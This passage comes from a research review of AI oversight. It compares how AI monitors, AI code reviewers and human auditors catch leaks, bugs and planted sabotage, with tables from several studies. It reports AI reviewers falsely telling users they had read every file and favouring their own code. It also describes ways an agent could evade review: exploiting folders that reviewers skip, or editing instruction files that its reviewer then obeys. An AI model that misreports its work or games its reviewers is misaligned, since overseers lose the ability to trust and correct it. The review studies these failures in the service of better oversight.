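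Xu found no sign that more capable models did better without the instruction. The rank correlation between capability and performance was 0.15, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. But nine models are too few to rule out a relation. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.57 to 0.74, and if the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are also well behind current ones. Several gave almost the same verdict every time, which produces a score near 50% however capable the model is.

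The claim in the study's subtitle that what monitors miss "is not capability" is too strong, because the added instruction supplied an idea that a more capable monitor might have had by itself. The result does show that most of these models could carry out the check much better than their unaided scores suggested.

In another experiment, Xu used only leaks that looked like clean answers and varied the evidence and instructions given to the monitors. Some monitors saw a second run of the same request, in which only the other customer's data had changed. If the assistant's answer changed, it must have depended on that data. Other monitors saw the customer's true value.

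| Evidence | No instruction | Told to compare the values |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The true value | 68.2% | 100.0% |

In the top right cell, the monitor had no second value to compare, so Xu told it to imagine the second run. Reasoning did not make up for the missing evidence, as the monitor usually repeated the value it had already seen and its guess matched the real one 1.2% of the time. The 100% in the bottom right cell applied to all six models Xu tested there.

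However, telling a reviewer what to look for works best when someone already knows where the flaw will be, because the reviewer may miss flaws elsewhere. When Xu told monitors to compare only the requested detail, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When told to flag any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean conversations.

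### Frontier models as reviewers

The strongest current models might think of the right questions themselves. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten recent models write code for a series of requests on real projects and then review the code. Each model contributed 109 wrong and 109 correct implementations of the same requests, and each reviewed all 2,180, for a total of 21,800 reviews. Reviewers did not know which model had written the code. They could write and run their own tests, with up to 60 model calls per review.

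The "projects completed" column shows how often each model, working as an author, finished a series of 20 requests with all the hidden tests passing. The last column is Youden's J, the share of wrong code rejected plus the share of correct code accepted, minus 1. Random guessing gives 0 and perfect review gives 1.

| Model | Projects completed | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Youden's J |
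|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 |
| GPT-6.1 | 50.3% | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 | 45.2% | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
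| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |

(J counts a review without a verdict as a failure, so it can be lower than the other two columns suggest.)

Most reviewers accepted nearly everything, while the three GPT models rejected about half of the correct code. The two best programmers were also the two best reviewers, but there is no clear pattern among the other eight. The rank correlation between the first and last columns is about 0.4, which could easily be due to chance with ten models.

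These were unusually difficult cases. Agents had submitted every wrong implementation as finished, so the sample leaves out mistakes that they found and fixed themselves. The reviewers might therefore catch most ordinary bugs despite their low scores here. Still, the scores suggest that another capable model often fails to catch what the first one missed, as one would expect if models make the same mistakes.

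Why the reviewers failed is less clear. They could run the code, and their tests did so in at least 94% of reviews. But the best reviewer's tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 13% of pairs. The hidden tests may occasionally have required something that the request did not make clear, which would be an information gap. But the same author also produced a correct version for every request, so this is unlikely to explain most cases. More often, the reviewers probably tested the wrong things.

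The GPT reviewers were also much more lenient with their own code, although nobody had told them it was theirs. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected fewer of their own correct implementations.

### Three causes of failure

These experiments point to three ways for a reviewer to miss a flaw, each with a different remedy.

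| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer does not see the evidence | A leaked address looks just like the customer's own | Supply the evidence, such as a second run |
| The reviewer does not understand the evidence | Llama reads "passed" as "failed" | Use a more capable reviewer, or let a program act on the result |
| The reviewer does not know what to look for | A monitor approves a blood group as an address | Ask a specific question |

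A weak model that reads everything can therefore fail in ways that a capable model with a narrow view does not. It may misread plain evidence, or approve work when it should say that it cannot tell. But even capable models often fail to recognise what they are missing. When Xu let monitors answer "cannot verify" in cases that no one could decide, they did so only 12.6% of the time. Llama approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean conversations.

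Not knowing what to look for is hard to classify. It belongs to the capability gap as defined earlier, because two reviewers with the same material can differ in which questions they ask. But a single sentence from someone else can sometimes fix it, as a missing file can. If a reviewer with all the evidence misses a flaw at first but catches it once someone names the right question, it understood the evidence well enough; if it still misses the flaw, it probably did not.

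The causes can also occur together. A reviewer that has not seen the file defining find_orders might not recognise the dangerous line even with the file in view. Supplying the file would then reveal a second problem without improving the review. An experiment that changes only the view, or only the model, can therefore give a misleading answer.

### A two-by-two experiment

A better experiment would give the same patches to a weak and a strong reviewer, each with a narrow and a wide view. Researchers would set each reviewer's threshold so that it wrongly flagged, say, 10% of clean patches, and then compare the shares of flaws caught. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

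| Reviewer | Patch and four random files | Patch and the files it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 30% | 35% |
| Strong model | 40% | 80% |

The wider view adds 5 points for the weak model and 40 for the strong one. A strong reviewer with a narrow view would then be a poor stand-in for a weak one, because giving it more files would solve a problem that the weak reviewer would still have. If the wider view instead added 40 points for both, most of the weak model's failures with the narrow view would also come from missing information.

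Similar scores are not enough to show that two reviewers fail in the same way. The weak model with the wide view and the strong model with the narrow view catch 35% and 40% of flaws in this example, but they might catch different ones. Suppose each catches 40 of 100 flaws. If their successes were unrelated, they would agree on about 52 flaws, with 16 caught by both and 36 missed by both. If they actually agreed on 90, their similarity, on the measure that corrects for chance agreement, would be

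(0.90 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.79

That would be good evidence that missing information can have a similar effect to missing ability, at least for those flaws. A similarity near zero would mean the equal scores were a coincidence.

The choice of patches matters as much as the choice of models. Some flaws should be visible in the patch, and others should depend on a file outside it. For each flaw of the second kind, the researchers could also write a version of the outside file that makes the same patch harmless. A reviewer without access to the file could then only guess whether the patch is flawed.

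The wide view must also leave some work for the reviewer. Seeing the official test results made an 8-billion-parameter model almost perfect in Guo and colleagues' study, and the true value together with an instruction did the same for Xu's monitors. Ability makes little difference when the evidence nearly gives the answer, and none when there is no useful evidence, so an experiment at either extreme would wrongly suggest that weak and strong reviewers are alike. Kenton and colleagues' reading tasks, which tested four judges both with and without access to the article, avoided both extremes, and code review experiments need a similar middle ground.

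Two models also differ in more than ability: one may reject more patches in general, as the GPT reviewers did, or have learned from different data. Comparing several sizes of model from one family would be fairer than comparing a small model and a large model from different developers. With 200 flawed patches in each cell, the 35-point difference above would have a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the experiment could detect a large effect but might miss one of 10 points.

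Repeating all four cells with a hint would separate the remaining two causes. For the find_orders patch, the hint could be "Check whether this function keeps the customer's text separate from the database command." If the weak model with the wide view then caught most of the flaws, it had only needed to be told what to check. The clean patches would need the same hints, since otherwise a reviewer could catch every flaw by rejecting any patch that came with a hint.

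## What reviewers with full access read and miss

The random-file design assumes that real overseers cannot read everything, and Overman and Bayati call the earlier version of their experiment, which had no random files, "less realistic". In other researchers' studies of reviewers with full access, the reviewers often still looked at only part of the material, though they had usually chosen that part themselves. They also missed many problems in what they had read.

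### Files that reviewers did not open

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI models on five reviewing jobs. Three involved code, such as deciding whether a payments service of 221 files was ready for release, and two involved documents. The researchers planted between one and four defects in each set of files. Each model did each job 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the code jobs, for a total of 1,140 reviews.

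All the files fit in the reviewers' context windows. The largest set would fill 76% of the smallest context window among the eight commercial models, and every other set would fill 27% or less. One of the code jobs came to only about 17,400 tokens.

The researchers counted a file as opened if the model saw even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient standard, reviewers opened every file in only 32.1% of runs. In the other 774 runs, they described their reading to the user as follows:

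| What the reviewer told the user | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|
| It had read everything | 52.8% |
| Nothing about the gap | 27.5% |
| It had not read everything | 19.6% |

In one run, Claude Fable 5 checked the security of 100 files that configured a company's servers. It opened 78 files and saw 48% of the lines, then told the user, "I read all ~100 files across every stack." The only planted defect, a fraud alarm with its automatic response switched off, was in one of the 22 files it had not opened. In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 mathematical proofs and claimed to have read all 240 in full.

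These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use. The researchers made the jobs long and spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler jobs did not reliably produce the behaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe overselling in 1.8% of real coding sessions. That figure excludes milder cases, though, and few of those sessions probably involved reading a hundred files.

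The models could have read more than they did. In a further experiment with six of them, Smyth and colleagues either required reviewers to share the reading with helper agents or forbade it. With helpers, the average share of lines read rose from 67% to 87%, and the share of planted defects reported from 50% to 70%. Incomplete reviews became more likely to mislead the user (94%, up from 81%), so the researchers conclude that delegation does not improve honesty. But the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, so the share of all reviews that misled the user fell from 46% to about 30%.

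### Chosen views and random views

A reviewer that opens 78 of 100 files sees far more than one that draws four. If each reviewer's 78 files were a random draw, they would include the fraud alarm 78% of the time, and ten reviewers would all miss it less than once in three million attempts.

But the 22 unopened files were clustered in the parts of the project that dealt with monitoring, costs, internet addresses and scaling. In another run of the same job, the same model left 15 files unopened, nearly all of them dashboards, address records, budgets and a scaling policy. If every copy of a model skips the same folder, adding more copies as reviewers will not help find a flaw there, and an agent could exploit the habit. Two runs are too few to tell how common this is, but Smyth and colleagues could check their records for how often different runs skipped the same files.

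An operator also knows less about what a reviewer saw when the reviewer chose the files. Overman and Bayati could look up which four files each reviewer had drawn. An operator who lets reviewers choose has to check the record of what they opened, because reviewers' own accounts of what they read are unreliable.

Smyth and colleagues also compared what reviewers missed:

| Type of review | Planted defects missed |
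|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, claimed to be complete | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 76.8% |

The honest reviewers missed the most defects, partly because more of them were checking proofs, where defects were harder to find. However, their users knew that the review was incomplete.

Whether the reviewer had seen the evidence mattered much more. Reviewers reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen every relevant line, and 1.8% when they had not. On these figures, missing information explains most of the failures. However, the researchers had chosen defects that a model would report when shown only the relevant files, which excluded flaws too difficult for the model to recognise.

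Even so, reviewers failed to report about one in six of the defects they had fully seen. When given a single faulty proof, a model sometimes rewrote the faulty step correctly and then approved the proof. It seems to have recognised a familiar argument without checking the proof as written.

### Opening the file and missing the bug

Ordinary bugs are often harder to recognise. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 patches to open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. AI reviewers could read the whole repository and run code. The results for six strong models were:

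| Stage | Share of reviews |
|---|---|
| Opened the faulty file | 95.6% |
| Commented on that file | 80.2% |
| Identified the bug | 56.2% |

Reviewers missed the bug in 43.8% of reviews, but they failed to open the faulty file in only 4.4% of reviews. They had therefore opened the right file in about nine-tenths of the reviews where they missed the bug.

These figures do not show that nine-tenths of the failures came from a lack of ability. Reviewers hardly need to search for the faulty file, because the patch introduced the bug and so normally changes that file. They may also have needed a second file to understand the bug, and the figures do not show whether they opened it. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the patch, after adjusting for other differences such as patch size.

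The benchmark also included Claude Haiku 4.5, the model Overman and Bayati used for their random-file reviewers. Haiku 4.5 had access to the whole repository, and its five most serious comments covered 43% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 23% of those they had let through. For Claude Opus 5, the best model, the figures were 80% and 64%. Both models had the same material, so the difference comes from how they used it, though Opus 5 also ran with a much higher reasoning setting. Haiku 4.5 would probably have missed many flaws in the SWE-bench experiment even with full access, unless planted security flaws are much easier to spot than ordinary bugs.

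Reviewers spent 39% of their turns reading files and 36% searching, but only 8% running code. Review length varied by model, with half of GPT-5.6 Sol's reviews finished by turn 17 and half of Opus 5's by turn 35.

Running code can produce evidence that is not in any file. When Opus 5 reviewed a patch to yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, it fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the project's code. The code extracted an ID from only two of the nine livestream pages Opus 5 tested. But a reviewer also has to choose the right test, which Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers often failed to do.

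Some reviewers may have noticed a bug and left it out of the review. When Yang and colleagues asked four models for more comprehensive reviews, the share of bugs identified in the top five comments rose by 4 to 6 percentage points for three of them, at a similar cost. The request made little difference to Opus 5, which already wrote longer reviews. The researchers did not measure how many of the extra comments were wrong.

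Access to more code also gives a reviewer more misleading material to rely on. In the Selenium case described earlier, every model treated the author's incorrect comment as correct. In a patch to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 used the faulty line as its example of correct code and mostly checked other parts of the same file.

### What the repository does not contain

Reviewers did much worse on problems that require knowledge of what a project's maintainers want. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied instruction files, which give coding agents rules for a repository, such as which commands to run and which files to leave alone. No automatic test can show whether such an instruction is necessary or up to date, so review is the main safeguard. About 72% of the changes to these files, across 2,870 patches, received no substantive review from a person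 or an AI system.

The researchers then gave three AI reviewers the full repository for 446 of the patches and compared their reviews with 1,912 concerns that people had raised.

| Reviewer | Human concerns recovered |
|---|---|
| OpenCode (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 3.9% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 3.2% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 1.3% |
| At least one of the three | 6.9% |

They recovered none of the 38 complaints about files, commands or practices that did not exist, and only one of the 146 complaints that an instruction was too trivial to be useful.

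Yang, He and Zhou describe this blindness as "structural, not informational", because the reviewers had the repository. But a repository leaves out much of what its maintainers know. One maintainer asked whether the project really wanted AI systems to use a certain feature, and another said a note was meant for the maintainer, not the agent. An excellent programmer new to the project could easily miss both points. On concerns like these, a reviewer who has read every file still lacks information. By contrast, a reviewer can usually check whether a folder exists, so missing that kind of error is more likely a failure of ability or effort.

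The recovery rates also depend on how much the reviewers wrote. People had raised an average of 4.3 concerns per patch, while 32% of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters. An AI comment counted only if it raised the same concern in the same direction, so a different but valid criticism did not count. On ordinary code, single AI tools had recovery rates of 20% to 32% in one comparable test that the researchers cite.

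Instruction files are another risk to oversight. The reviewing tools loaded the instruction file under review as part of their own instructions, and in several cases the reviewer followed the rules it was supposed to judge. An agent that can edit such a file may therefore be able to influence its own reviewer.

### Ninety minutes to audit a research project

People also struggle to review complex work when they have a nearly complete record of it. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a human researcher stood in for a dishonest AI. The researcher carried out ten research projects honestly and produced twelve sabotaged versions, each meant to reach a wrong main conclusion.

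The 25 auditors had varying experience of machine learning and AI safety, and carried out 104 audits. They had the final report, the code, the results, and a log of file changes and commands. The log did not include the researcher's private reasoning or conversations with coding agents. Auditors also received two AI-written audits of each project, and could use other AI systems and rerun experiments with no limit on computing costs. They could work on each project for up to 90 minutes.

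Their AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have done no better than chance. They fully identified 17% of the acts of sabotage they encountered and missed 74% altogether. Their probability estimates were slightly less accurate overall than a constant estimate of 50% would have been.

About half of the audited projects were sabotaged, and the auditors knew to expect this. Real sabotage may be much rarer. With a threshold of 50%, auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 honest ones. Shenoy and colleagues apply these rates to a setting where 1% of projects are sabotaged. Among 10,000 projects, auditors would flag

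sabotaged: 100 × 30/55 ≈ 55

honest: 9,900 × 17/49 ≈ 3,435

Only 55 of the 3,490 flags, or 1.6%, would be correct. A flag would raise the operator's estimate of the probability of sabotage only from 1% to 1.6%, and 45 sabotaged projects would not be flagged. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 35% to about 0.6%. Auditors who expected sabotage to be rare would probably flag fewer projects, but they would then miss more sabotage. At a threshold of 90%, the auditors flagged no honest projects and only 2 of the 55 sabotaged cases.

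More time may have helped, as the AUROC rose from 0.51 after 30 minutes to 0.59 after 90, but this could be chance. Combining several people's reports looked more promising. On the most serious acts of sabotage, with half credit for a partial diagnosis, one 90-minute audit scored 25%, while three people's 30-minute reports together scored 39%. The 39% assumes that someone can tell the correct diagnoses from the wrong ones. Each person had access to the whole record, so dividing the work this way didn't split a flaw's evidence between reviewers. All the human audits together still completely missed 16 of the 33 acts.

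Shenoy and colleagues also gave the record to nine AI models, which could not run experiments. More capable models identified more of the sabotage, with a correlation of 0.84 between general capability and identification score. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 32% fully identified and an AUROC of 0.73. All the models had the same material, so this is good evidence that ability matters when access is equal, although it comes from only nine models and ten research questions. Xu found no clear relation of this kind, but that task required one simple check rather than a judgement about a whole project.

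### How developers ration their attention

In ordinary software work, people have to decide how much checking is worth their time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were less capable, and the developers' accounts may differ from what they actually did.

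The developers gave most attention to code that others would depend on. One said they read and approved every line of such code, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. They rarely watched agents work. Instead, many divided a job into small pieces beforehand to make each result easier to check. Reviewing was still slow, partly because an agent asked to fix one thing might change several others, and the developer then had to read everything again.

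Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts that developers used when reviewing finished work:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was unfamiliar.

The first three save time by giving up information the developer could have had. The partial view they give is very different from four random files, because a plan or summary covers the whole change in little detail, while a random file shows one small part of the project in full. The agent also writes the summary and often helps write the plan and tests, so it can influence what the developer sees.

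Developers used the fourth shortcut when they lacked the knowledge to judge the work. One gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident if they agreed, although different models often make the same mistakes. Another had released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer said, while admitting to being no judge of Go. Access to more files would not have made up for that developer's lack of ability.
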